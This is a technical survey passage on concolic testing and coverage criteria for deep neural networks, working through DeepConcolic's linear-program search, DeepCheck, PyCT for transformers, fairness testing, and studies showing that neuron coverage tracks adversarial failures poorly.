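For neuron coverage, "closest" in step 2 means that the neuron's sum is nearest to the value at which the neuron switches on. Sums can be much larger in one layer than in another, so DeepConcolic rescales them by layer, using averages from sample inputs. On the small network, the input (0.1, 0) leaves A3 off with a sum of −0.1 and B3 off with a sum of −0.4. Over the three inputs in the network's first table, sums in the second hidden layer are on average almost six times as large as those in the first hidden layer. After rescaling, B3's −0.4 counts as about −0.07, so DeepConcolic would try B3 before A3.

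Step 4 is necessary because the starting test may itself be a generated input, and small changes can add up over many rounds. The check therefore measures the distance to the original labelled inputs.

The robustness oracle checks the test suite for adversarial examples only after the search is over. This separation makes the oracle easy to replace, but it also means that the search doesn't look for wrong labels, so any adversarial examples are by-products of seeking coverage.

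### Why a fixed activation pattern gives a linear program

A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimizing or maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Solvers can handle LPs efficiently, but a ReLU network is linear only within a single activation pattern.

The tester therefore decides in advance which neurons will be on, and an inequality on each sum ensures that the solution respects the decision. With t for the existing test, x for the new input, u for a neuron's sum and v for its output, the LP is

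```
minimise d, subject to

for every input coordinate i:   -d <= x[i] - t[i] <= d
for every neuron involved:      u = bias + sum of (weight * v) over the previous layer
if the neuron should be on:     u >= 0  and  v = u
if the neuron should be off:    u < 0   and  v = 0
```

The weights, the biases and t are known numbers, and the solver finds values for everything else. In the first hidden layer, the coordinates of x replace v. The quantity d is the L-infinity distance between the old input and the new one. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance wouldn't work because it involves squares.

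For neuron coverage, DeepConcolic reverses the state of the target neuron and keeps all neurons in earlier layers in the states they had for the input t. It leaves out the other neurons in the target's layer and all later layers because they don't affect the target.

### Solving for B3

With (0.1, 0) as the starting test, A1 and A2 are on and A3 is off. If these states stay the same, A1 passes on 4·x1 + x2, A2 passes on −2·x2 and A3 passes on nothing. The sum at B3 is then

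```
B3 = -1*(4*x1 + x2) + 4*(-2*x2) = -4*x1 - 9*x2
```

and the complete LP is

```
minimise d, subject to

-d <= x1 - 0.1 <= d
-d <= x2 <= d
 4*x1 + x2 >= 0         A1 stays on
-2*x2 >= 0              A2 stays on
-x1 + x2 < 0            A3 stays off
-4*x1 - 9*x2 >= 0       B3 switches on
```

This problem is small enough to solve by hand. B3's sum starts at −0.4 and has to rise by 0.4. Lowering x1 by d raises the sum by 4d, and lowering x2 by d raises it by 9d, so lowering both raises it by 13d. The smallest d that works is 0.4/13, or about 0.031, which gives a new input of about (0.069, −0.031). At this input, A1, A2 and A3 have sums of about 0.25, 0.06 and −0.10, so all three keep their states. Adding the input to the suite raises neuron coverage from four of the six neurons to five.

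The exact solution sets B3's sum to zero, the lowest value that counts as on. Solutions like this tend to lie on a boundary because the LP makes the smallest change that meets the requirement. The 2021 version of DeepConcolic can explore further from the starting test. According to Berthier and colleagues, it draws a random minimum distance for each LP, by default between 1/255 and about 0.1 for images.

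For SS coverage, the LP also has to switch a condition neuron while the other neurons in its layer keep their states. DeepConcolic picks the condition neuron whose sum is nearest to zero, which is a rough guide at best. For B3 and the input (0.1, 0), it would pick A2, whose sum is zero, but the LP for (A2, B3) has no solution. A3 is the next nearest, and the only solution for (A3, B3) is (0, 0). A1 is the furthest from switching, yet the LP for (A1, B3) has many solutions, the nearest just over 0.08 away.

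### What a failed search means

If the search for B3 starts from (0.1, 0.05) instead, A1 is still on, but A2 and A3 are off, so B3 receives only A1's output, multiplied by −1. A1's sum is positive for every input with this pattern, which keeps B3 below zero, so the LP has no solution. But the input (0.057, 0.093), only 0.043 away, turns B3 on. The LP excludes it because A3 is on there, and the LP requires A3 to stay off.

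The worked solution depends on whether a neuron at zero counts as on or off. If A2 counted as off at (0.1, 0), the search from that input would fail for the same reason.

Sun and colleagues write that the LP method is guaranteed to return a pair of inputs if one exists. The guarantee holds only for the chosen starting input and the fixed pattern of earlier neurons. To show that no input turns on B3, a tester would have to solve an LP for each pattern that the first hidden layer can produce. The small network has six such patterns, excluding inputs that make a sum exactly zero. One digit classifier used by Sun and colleagues has 67 neurons in its first hidden layer, giving about 1.5 × 10^20 conceivable patterns.

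*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* states that deciding whether any test suite can meet a given requirement is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. Checking whether an existing suite meets the requirement is quick.

When DeepConcolic misses a solution, as with B3, it records the requirement in the same way as one that no input can meet. If it reports 95% coverage, the remaining 5% could be either kind. Complete verifiers can tell them apart for some networks, but they need much more computation.

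The LPs also get larger with each layer, as Berthier and colleagues show with their classifier for pictures of clothing. On the first ReLU layer, ten rounds of testing for neuron coverage took up to 15 minutes and raised coverage from 37.5% to 37.8%. For SS coverage one convolutional layer deeper, a typical LP had more than 100,000 constraints. Even with a faster commercial solver, ten attempts took up to 15 minutes, produced three new tests, and raised SS coverage from zero to 0.003%.

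### Other search methods for larger networks

DeepConcolic can replace the LP with a global optimisation method that tries to change as few pixels as possible. On the clothing classifier, 100 rounds of this method took less than a minute and raised neuron coverage from 36.5% to 56.9%. That run counted neurons in all three ReLU layers, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those from the LP run, but it was clearly faster. However, the method was too slow for SS coverage, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* leaves out that combination.

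For networks with millions of neurons, Sun and colleagues use gradient search. To cover a pair of neurons, the algorithm takes an image from the dataset and makes a second by shifting the first one's pixels slightly in the direction that most affects the network's output. If neurons outside the pair have switched when they shouldn't have, the second image has changed too much, so the algorithm moves it back towards the first. If the pair hasn't changed as required, the algorithm moves the second image further away. A binary search adjusts the step size, and the algorithm gives up after a fixed number of steps.

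Each step requires only an ordinary gradient calculation, however many constraints an LP would need. But the algorithm searches along one path through a space with thousands of dimensions, so it can miss a solution even when the LP would find one.

Whether this still counts as concolic testing depends partly on the definition. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* classes optimisation as symbolic analysis because optimisation considers many possible inputs at once. Berthier and colleagues list only the LP and pixel-based engines as concolic, and group gradient search separately with random mutation.

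### Lipschitz coverage

DeepConcolic can also search for inputs to which the network is unusually sensitive. A number c is a Lipschitz constant for a function f if the output never changes by more than c times the change in the input:

```
distance(f(x), f(y)) <= c * distance(x, y)     for all inputs x and y
```

In the worked LP, B3's sum is −4·x1 − 9·x2 while A1 and A2 are on and A3 is off, so an L-infinity change of d in the input can change the sum by at most 13d. With A1 and A3 on and A2 off, the sum becomes −13·x1 + 8·x2 and the limit rises to 21d. This is the highest limit for any of the six patterns, so 21 is a Lipschitz constant for B3's sum over the whole input plane, whereas 13 is too small to be one.

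For Lipschitz coverage, the tester chooses a value of c and a set of small regions, such as those around 50 images. A region is covered when the suite contains two inputs from it that violate the inequality. As printed, the paper's definition measures the change in the input layer, which would make the inequality trivial, so the definition should presumably refer to a later layer.

The search holds the centre of the region fixed and looks for a second input that changes the output as much as possible. If this isn't enough, it holds the second input fixed and looks for a better input to pair with it. On one handwritten digit, the search found a pair whose change in output was 10.38 times its change in input, while the highest ratio among a million random pairs was 3.23.

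Unlike neuron coverage, Lipschitz coverage depends only on the function the network computes, regardless of its internal structure. When a region is covered, the search has found two inputs in it that demonstrate high sensitivity. Failing to cover a region is much weaker evidence that its sensitivity is low, because the search may have missed the most sensitive pair.

### DeepCheck and changes within one pattern

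DeepConcolic searches for inputs that produce new activation patterns. At about the same time, *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCheck, which keeps the activation pattern fixed and searches for an input that gets a new label.

DeepCheck translates the network into a program with an if-statement for each ReLU neuron and runs it on an image. It then treats one pixel as unknown and fixes the others. Every neuron's sum becomes a constant plus a multiple of that pixel, so a linear inequality can require the neuron to stay active or inactive, as it was in the run. Further inequalities require another label to have the highest score. A constraint solver then searches for a pixel value that satisfies them all.

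Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small digit classifier with ten neurons per layer, using one training image of each digit. In each image, between 1 and 47 of the 784 pixels could each change the label without switching any hidden neuron on or off. To find one of these pixels sooner, DeepCheck ranks all the pixels by their value multiplied by their effect on the predicted label's score. With this ranking, it had to try at most 21 pixels per image, compared with up to 516 when it tried them in order.

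These results cover only ten images and one very small network, but they show a limit of structural coverage. The original image and the altered one have the same activation pattern, so adding the altered image to a test suite that already contains the original can't raise neuron coverage, activation-pattern coverage or SS coverage between hidden layers. A tool that searches only for inputs that raise these measures wouldn't search for the altered image.

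### Features in place of neurons

Guo and colleagues consider concolic testing limited because it focuses on neuron activations, which they regard as a shallow representation of a network's behaviour. The 2021 version of DeepConcolic can instead combine neurons into features. It runs the training data through the network and uses a standard statistical method, such as principal component analysis, to find a few combinations of neuron values that account for most of the variation in each layer. It then divides each feature's range into intervals.

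A Bayesian network, here a table of probabilities linking the features of successive layers, records how often the tests reach each interval. One criterion requires that no interval be rare. A stricter one also depends on which combinations of intervals in one layer occur with each interval in the next. By default, DeepConcolic extracts two features per layer and divides each into two intervals. Three layers of the clothing classifier would then have 12 intervals to cover, compared with 26,916 neurons.

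The features are linear combinations of neuron values, so an LP can still express a requirement to reach a given interval. Using features makes the list of requirements much shorter, but the result depends on how many features and intervals the tester chooses. A feature may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

### Testing transformers with PyCT

More recent work uses PyCT, a concolic tester for ordinary Python programs. It replaces chosen input values with objects that hold both a number and a formula. As the program runs, each operation updates both, and each branch adds a condition to a queue of paths to try.

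*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends PyCT to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The experiments, however, use small image classifiers. A transformer's attention layers calculate how much weight each part of the input should give to every other part. They turn scores into these weights with the softmax function, which uses exponentials. PyCT's solver can't handle exponentials, so the tester inserts their values from the last run as constants.

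Most branches in an attention layer come from a loop that finds the highest score in each row. The program subtracts this score from the others to avoid overflow. In one example, the input is the pair (2, 1), and the tester treats the first number as an unknown, v. The two scores in the second row are proportional to 6v + 6 and 12. The first is higher at v = 2, and the comparison reverses when v is less than 1. The solver returns v = −3, which changes the network's label from 9 to 8.

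Reversing this branch changes which part of the input gets the most weight. It doesn't switch the network to a different formula, as reversing a ReLU branch does, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

Hong and colleagues search directly for an input that changes the predicted label, rather than aiming for coverage. They point out that structural criteria need not correspond to label changes. The search may change only one input value, such as the red level of one pixel. The tester only approximates softmax, so it runs every candidate on the original network before counting it. The approximation can therefore make the tester miss a label change but not report a false one.

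On 100 images and five networks, PyCT's search changed the label in 300 of 500 cases within 15 minutes each. A search with access only to the networks' outputs succeeded in 75 cases. The comparison may overstate PyCT's advantage, because the other search had often stopped making progress, possibly after reaching its query limit. Hong and colleagues also include images that the network misclassified from the start, so a label change isn't always a new error.

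Their main proposal concerns the order of the queue. They estimate how much each neuron influences the output with a method called SHAP, then give each branch the priority

```
(1 - alpha) * log10(influence) - alpha * log10(path length + 1)
```

apart from a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. On a two-layer transformer, with a limit of 30 minutes per image, the results were as follows:

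| Order of the queue | Labels changed, out of 100 | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 56 | 468 s |
| Influence only (alpha = 0) | 40 | 1,800 s |
| Both (alpha = 0.6) | 60 | 230 s |
| Path length only (alpha = 1) | 60 | 239 s |

Hong and colleagues conclude that balancing influence and path length works best, but path length alone did almost as well, and influence alone did worse than the original queue. Most of the improvement seems to come from trying short paths first. The times also exclude calculating the influence scores, which wouldn't be needed when using path length alone.

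### Searching for unfair decisions

A concolic tester can also look for discrimination, where two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race, get different decisions. Huang and colleagues describe an early method from 2018 that approximates the network with a decision tree and runs symbolic execution on the tree.

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) applies PyCT to a neural network. Its tool, PyFair, joins two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same values for the ordinary attributes but can receive different values for the protected ones, and the combined network outputs 1 if the two decisions differ. Any input that produces a 1 describes a pair of people whom the original network treats unequally.

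This construction allows a concolic search to prove that no such pair exists among the inputs that the formulas describe, if the formulas describe the network's decisions exactly and the search exhausts every possible path without finding a 1. A search that runs out of time is inconclusive.

Exploring every path is hard because the second copy of the network doubles the number of neurons, which squares the number of conceivable activation patterns. For a network with six hidden neurons, the number rises from 64 to 4,096. Huang, Hong and Yu built some networks to be fair by design so they could test this kind of proof. They report that the growing number of paths and the computation needed to solve the constraints still limit such proofs.

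## Test-generation experiments and what they found

In a typical experiment, a tool generates inputs to raise a network's coverage, and researchers count how many of those inputs make the network fail. The best-known experiments date from 2017 and 2018, and researchers have tested many later tools the same way.

### What the first tools found

DeepXplore, built by Pei and colleagues, modifies an existing input, called a seed, to make several networks disagree about it and to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. Pei and colleagues gave it 2,000 seeds for each of their 15 networks. The number of disagreements it found per network ranged from 789, for a detector of malicious PDF files, to 2,000, for each of three detectors of Android malware. It took about a second per disagreement, on average, on a laptop. Its inputs achieved 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of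 randomly chosen inputs, as expected of a tool designed to raise coverage.

Sun and colleagues tested their four MC/DC-inspired criteria on ten digit classifiers, each at least 97% accurate on MNIST. They used linear programming to generate pairs of inputs and recorded the share of pairs that were adversarial. The table gives the range across the ten networks.

| Criterion | Coverage reached | Adversarial share of test pairs |
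|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign (VS) | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value (SV) | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value (VV) | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

Networks with similar coverage could have very different failure rates. Two of them reached 99.7% and 99.8% SS coverage, but 18.9% of the pairs were adversarial for the first and 8.4% for the second. Sun and colleagues consider a network robust if it combines high coverage with a low adversarial share. On that reading, coverage measures how thoroughly the tester has searched, so only the adversarial share describes the network's behaviour.

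They also report that a few of their non-adversarial tests were enough for high neuron coverage, so a suite can reach high neuron coverage without containing any failures. Keeping only the pairs with the ten largest weights into each decision neuron gave similar SS coverage and shares of adversarial examples, so the discarded pairs seem to have added little.

The experiments on larger networks used gradient search. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the search reached more than 90% SS coverage. The paper also reports a "significant portion" of adversarial examples there, but gives no percentage. The experiment on the ImageNet classifier VGG-16 sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron sets. The share of adversarial examples was 10.5% when each set contained at most 0.1% of its layer's neurons, 13.6% with a limit of 0.5%, and 14.6% with a limit of 1%.

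The share rose to 22.7% when the search instead targeted neuron values beyond the training range. But those adversarial examples were much further from the original images, so the higher share doesn't necessarily make this a better way to find failures.

### DeepConcolic's results

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* compares the neuron coverage that DeepConcolic and DeepXplore reached from a single random image. DeepConcolic ran once with the L-infinity distance and once with a limit on the number of changed pixels. DeepXplore ran in three modes, which change the lighting or black out parts of the image.

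| Images | DeepConcolic, L-infinity | DeepConcolic, pixel count | DeepXplore, three modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6% | 95.9% | 80.8–82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 98.6% | 77.6–83.3% |

DeepConcolic reached more neurons than DeepXplore, but its search was slower and less restricted. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours on a 24-core machine and could change any pixel. The comparison therefore does not show which tool would do better with the same computing time and permitted changes.

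The next table gives the percentage of adversarial examples for each coverage target. An example counted only if it was within an L-infinity distance of 0.3 or differed in at most 100 pixels.

| Target | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, pixel count | CIFAR-10, pixel count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | Not run | Not run |
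| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

The smallest L-infinity distance between one of these adversarial examples and its original was 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. The fewest pixels changed in any example was one. For SS coverage on MNIST, the closest example was at a distance of about 0.12.

SS coverage is stricter than neuron coverage, yet it produced a smaller share of adversarial examples on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Of the other two targets, neuron coverage produced a larger share on MNIST and boundary coverage did on CIFAR-10, at least under the L-infinity distance.

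The 0.02% figure is also at least 290 times lower than the 5.8% to 18.9% that Sun and colleagues report for SS coverage on MNIST. The two experiments used different networks, and *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* covered only some of the neurons. It also started from 1,000 images, which probably count as part of the suite and lower the percentage. These differences make it hard to know what caused the gap, but the share of failures clearly depends on much more than the coverage criterion.

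### Does coverage deserve the credit?

These searches slightly change an input that the network classifies correctly and check whether the label changes. Image classifiers have adversarial examples close to many of their inputs, so such a search is likely to find some whatever its target is.

The LP method also minimises the distance to the original input, an objective Sun and colleagues say they chose "to find good adversarial examples". The oracle counts a new label as a failure only if the input is close to a correctly labelled one, and minimising the distance ensures that as many tests as possible meet this condition. Keeping the change small doesn't make a new label more likely, and may make it less likely.

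A failure count needs a baseline. If equally small changes, made without any coverage target, turned 10% of VGG-16's test pairs into adversarial ones, the 10.5% found with SS coverage would be almost no evidence in favour of SS coverage.

The right control is the same search with the same starting inputs, distance limit and computing time, but no coverage target. For DeepConcolic, this could mean solving each LP for a randomly chosen neuron, whether or not the suite has already covered it. If both versions found equally many failures, the results would be due to the search rather than the coverage target.

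Neither Sun and colleagues nor *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* reports such a control. The concolic paper has a random baseline for Lipschitz coverage, but that experiment compares a directed search with random pairs of inputs and measures sensitivity instead of wrong labels.

Pei and colleagues did run the control. DeepXplore's objective contains a term for neuron coverage, and setting its weight to zero leaves the rest of the search unchanged. They ran both versions three times on 2,000 MNIST seeds:

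| Run | Failures without coverage term | Failures with it | Neuron coverage without | Neuron coverage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Aiming for coverage reduced the number of failures by 10% to 14%. It also seems to slow the search. When Pei and colleagues raised the weight of the coverage term from 0.5 to 3, the average time to the first failure increased on all five of their datasets. The increase ranged from about 11% for the Android malware detectors to about 67% for the PDF malware detectors.

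Pei and colleagues argue that the number of failures is a poor measure, because a tester can make many copies of one failure by slightly changing a failing image. They wanted the coverage term to produce more diverse failures and report that diversity rose by 7% to 30%.

The argument is reasonable, but the measure of diversity is weak. It is the average L1 distance between each generated image and its seed, so it doesn't compare the generated images with one another. In this experiment, DeepXplore could only lighten or darken the whole image. A larger distance therefore mostly means a bigger change in brightness, and a hundred equally dark images would count as very diverse.

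Pei and colleagues also found that retraining a network on DeepXplore's inputs improved its accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs. This suggests that the inputs are useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because the three sets of inputs come from different methods.

The control used only one dataset and three runs, so it can't show whether coverage helps in general. But it provides no evidence that aiming for neuron coverage finds more failures.

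### Later fuzzers

Much of the later work uses fuzzing. *RobOT* (2021) describes two tools that try to increase coverage under the DeepGauge criteria: DeepHunter, which picks its seeds at random, and ADAPT, which combines several adaptive strategies. It also notes that researchers use ordinary adversarial attacks to generate tests. These attacks have no coverage target, so they are an obvious comparison for any tool that has one.

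Neuron coverage is still a target for test generation. The fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) keeps a mutated input if it activates a new neuron or violates the property under test. Concolic testing has partly moved away from coverage, and recent work on transformers uses PyCT to search directly for label changes.

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) compared seven coverage criteria as targets for fuzzing. They tested each criterion with three ways of choosing seeds on four image datasets, running each of the 84 combinations for 15,000 iterations. Retraining the networks on the failures raised their accuracy on held-out fuzzed images by an average of 77.5 percentage points, with only modest differences between the criteria.

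The differences in running time were much larger. The fastest criterion, which measures how far the tests lie from the centre of their class in the network's final layer, took about two hours on average. Neuron coverage took nearly 19 hours and k-multisection coverage more than two days. If the benefits are similar, there is little reason to use the slower neuron-based criteria.

Every set-up used some coverage criterion, so the study can't show what fuzzing would achieve without one. Similar results from seven very different criteria could mean that they all help equally or that none helps. The gain of 77.5 points is also less impressive than it sounds, because the fuzzer collects images that the network gets wrong, so accuracy on them presumably starts near zero.

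Vekariya and colleagues also measured the share of seeds that led to at least one failure. It was 7% with TensorFuzz's seed selection method, 65% with DeepHunter's, and 78% with their own. A large number of failures can therefore come from a small part of the test data, which supports Pei and colleagues' warning about relying on the raw count.

*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) comes closer to providing the missing control. It tests neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with explicit rules. It compares guided and random selection of inputs to develop further, using the same seeds, mutations, validity checks and number of queries. Guided selection did better in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In three of them, the results for guided and random selection were 12.68% against 1.13%, 18.10% against 2.58%, and 10.21% against 1.07%.

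Guidance can clearly make a big difference, but the fuzzer's guidance did not use neuron coverage. It combined five other signals: boundary pressure, uncertainty in linking inputs to symbols, drift in the network's internal representation, violated constraints and novelty. Some of these seem much more closely related to the failures themselves than a count of active neurons. The result is a good argument for guided search and shows that researchers can run this kind of control, but it isn't evidence for structural coverage.

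### How realistic the failures are

A failure matters more if the input that causes it could occur in use, so Pei and colleagues tried to keep DeepXplore's test inputs realistic by limiting the changes it could make. For images, it could alter the lighting, cover one small rectangle to imitate something blocking the camera, or add tiny black rectangles to imitate dirt on the lens. For Android malware, it could add entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, but not delete any, so the app would keep working. In one case, the detector marked malware as harmless after DeepXplore added entries that included a Bluetooth feature, a change that a malware author could also make.

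The failures that LPs and gradient search find are less natural. In the VGG-16 experiment, Sun and colleagues observed that each adversarial example changed around half of the pixels very slightly. The network labels one of these images, a traffic light, as lipstick. A camera is very unlikely to produce that exact pattern of changes by accident, although an attacker with access to the image file could. DeepConcolic's adversarial digits gradually reverse black and white, which is also an unlikely fault in a scanner or camera.

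Vekariya and colleagues alter images with effects such as fog, rain, motion blur and different brightness. They avoid strict distance limits because fog changes nearly every pixel and may exceed any limit small enough to guarantee that the label stays the same. Without these limits, the images are more relevant to driving, but the oracle is weaker. If the fog is thick enough to hide a traffic sign, a person couldn't read the sign either, so the network's wrong answer isn't really an error.

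Testers can be confident of the correct label when they change an input only slightly, but the failures they find mostly concern deliberate attacks. Larger, more natural changes reveal failures that are more relevant to ordinary use, though someone may have to check that the original label still applies.

### From a component to a whole system

Even a realistic failure in a network may not cause the surrounding system to fail. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used DeepConcolic to study this in a system that tracks vehicles in aerial video. Each frame covers about 35 square kilometres, and a vehicle takes up less than 10 by 10 pixels. One neural network decides whether a small patch contains a moving vehicle, and another locates vehicles in patches that may contain several.

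The system then uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements. The filter predicts the vehicle's position in the next frame and corrects the prediction with the nearest detection. If no detection is close enough, the filter uses the prediction alone and its uncertainty estimate grows, so the system searches a wider area in the next frame.

The researchers used DeepConcolic to alter one to four consecutive frames, at different points on tracks of up to 30 frames, so that the networks would miss the vehicle. In some cases, the system followed a clearly different path from the original. In others, the track moved away for a while and then returned, because the rest of the system compensated for the missed detections.

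The effect depended on when the networks failed. On one track, altering frames 5 and 6 caused a larger deviation than altering frames 11 and 12. More failures didn't always cause a larger deviation. On another track, altering frames 9 and 10 caused a larger deviation than altering frames 9, 10 and 11.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing the networks alone is not enough. They show example tracks but give no overall failure rate, so it's unclear how often the system recovers. They also assume an attacker who can alter the video before it reaches the networks, so the results apply better to deliberate interference than to bad weather or a dirty lens. Still, the tracks show that the number of adversarial examples in a component does not reliably predict the harm they would cause.

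## Controlled studies of whether neuron coverage tracks faults

If coverage is useful for judging test suites, then when two suites have the same number of tests, the one with higher coverage should usually expose more faults. Early experiments rarely checked this. Researchers typically measured the coverage of a set of ordinary images, added an equal number of adversarial images and measured again. Coverage rose, and they took this as evidence that it responds to faults.

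Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed what is wrong with this comparison. (The paper also goes by the title *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*.) They measured k-multisection coverage on ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier, and tried adding ordinary images as well as adversarial ones:

| Test suite | Coverage |
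|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more ordinary images | 64.50% |

Adding adversarial images raised coverage, but adding ordinary images raised it slightly more. As with conventional software, larger test suites tend to have higher coverage, whatever they contain.

### Adversarial inputs in every region

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) raised a different problem with the early experiments. A coverage criterion divides a network's possible behaviour into regions, such as sections of each neuron's range, and coverage rises when a test reaches a new region. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, but the available natural images were spread very sparsely across them.

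Chen and colleagues describe Li's experiments, which used two datasets, as evidence that the search for adversarial inputs may contribute more to finding errors than structural coverage does. Suppose natural test images reach 600 of a criterion's 1,000 regions, and a tool searches the other 400 and finds adversarial examples in 380 of them, or 95%. If the same search would also find adversarial examples in 95% of the regions that were already covered, targeting uncovered regions has added nothing.

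The finding also means that one correctly classified image can cover a region that contains adversarial examples. Smaller regions don't necessarily solve this, because DeepCheck found single-pixel changes that alter the label without changing the activation pattern. An uncovered region is also hard to interpret, since natural images may never reach it.

### Suites of equal size

For their main study, Chen and colleagues used nine combinations of network and dataset. Six were image classifiers, two predicted steering angles and one recognised spoken words. For each combination, they used one to four attack methods to generate as many adversarial inputs as there were ordinary test inputs. They built 500 suites for each attack. Every suite had 1,000 inputs, with the share of adversarial inputs chosen at random for each suite.

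They compared coverage with the adversarial share using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both measures rank the suites in the same order, −1 if the orders are exactly opposite, and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Chen and colleagues call a correlation moderate from 0.4 upwards. The table summarises their results over all 29 combinations of network, dataset and attack:

| Criterion | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Cases at 0.4 or above |
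|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.86 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Top-k neuron | −0.98 | 0.53 | 2 |
| k-multisection | −0.99 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Neuron boundary | −0.67 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Strong neuron activation | −0.65 | 0.81 | 5 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | −0.25 | 0.99 | 13 |
| Distance-based surprise | −0.74 | 0.78 | 5 (of 25) |

Distance-based surprise has fewer cases because it doesn't apply to the steering networks. The results for suites of 100 and 500 inputs were similar.

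Only 11 of the 145 correlations for the five structural criteria reached 0.4. The correlation for k-multisection coverage was negative in 13 of 29 cases, and in those cases suites with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage. Chen and colleagues' explanation, which Li's work also suggests, is that adversarial inputs occupy the same regions as natural ones.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on sign-sign (SS) coverage, a criterion modelled on MC/DC, using one CIFAR-10 classifier, one attack and 200 suites of 1,000 inputs. The correlation was −0.54, compared with between −0.18 and 0.12 for the main study's five structural criteria on the same classifier and attack. SS coverage therefore did worse than all five, but this may not hold for other networks or attacks.

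The correlation depended heavily on the type of attack. On ResNet-20, strong neuron activation coverage had a correlation of 0.72 with FGSM, which changes the image in one step without minimizing the change. With the three attacks that do minimize it, the correlation was between 0.06 and 0.14. The criterion probably depends more on how far an input is from the training data than on whether the network gets it wrong. On one steering network, the same criterion had a correlation of 0.53 when the researchers blocked out parts of the image, but −0.65 when they changed the lighting.

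The likelihood-based version of surprise coverage, which Chen and colleagues class as non-structural, did best of the seven criteria, with at least moderate correlations for five of the nine combinations of network and dataset. But its results depend heavily on U, the upper limit on surprise. Chen and colleagues first set U to the highest value among all the test inputs. They then lowered it to leave out roughly the most surprising tenth:

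| Network | Correlations with the highest U | Correlations with the lower U |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 0.91 to 0.92 | −0.23 to 0.08 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.86 to −0.83 |

This is probably because many of the most surprising inputs are adversarial. Lowering the upper limit U excludes these inputs, so a suite with many of them covers fewer buckets. The good results come from a setting of U that excludes no inputs, although U is meant to exclude irrelevant ones.

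Chen and colleagues also built suites from ordinary inputs alone and compared each suite's coverage with the share of its inputs that the network got wrong. None of the 61 correlations reached 0.4, and 45 were not statistically significant. They attribute this to the small number of errors. The digit classifier is 98.68% accurate, so it misclassifies only about 13 images in a random suite of 1,000.

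That explanation doesn't fit the two ImageNet classifiers, which get about a third of the test images wrong. But even for these classifiers, the error rate varies little between random suites of 1,000 images, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. With so little variation to explain, even a useful criterion might show a weak correlation. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about adversarial inputs than about ordinary mistakes.

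### Comparing networks instead of suites

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied whether coverage is higher on more robust networks. They trained 14 network designs on the MNIST digits and 11 of those designs on CIFAR-10. They then attacked each of these 25 networks in three ways and retrained it separately on each set of adversarial examples, which added 75 retrained networks for a total of 100.

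They measured coverage on each dataset's standard test images, so every network for a dataset had the same test suite. They measured robustness with a Lipschitz constant for the whole network and the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest input change that can alter the label. A higher score means a more robust network.

The statistic was Kendall's tau, which is the share of network pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.16 to −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. At −0.29, the two measures rank about 35% of pairs in the same order. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was a low one, for strong neuron activation coverage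 on CIFAR-10.

Dong and colleagues also compared how much the adversarial examples had raised coverage with how much the network's robustness changed after retraining. The only significant correlation was negative, between top-k neuron coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. Retraining can change every weight, whereas fixing a bug in ordinary software usually changes only a few lines. Dong and colleagues suggest that the retrained network may be more like a new network than a repaired one.

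Two other measures, both of how well a retrained network preserved the original's behaviour, had moderate positive correlations with the change in CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. The study could therefore detect a relationship of that size, which makes its negative results for coverage more convincing. However, some correlations differed between network designs, and the GoogLeNet networks often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

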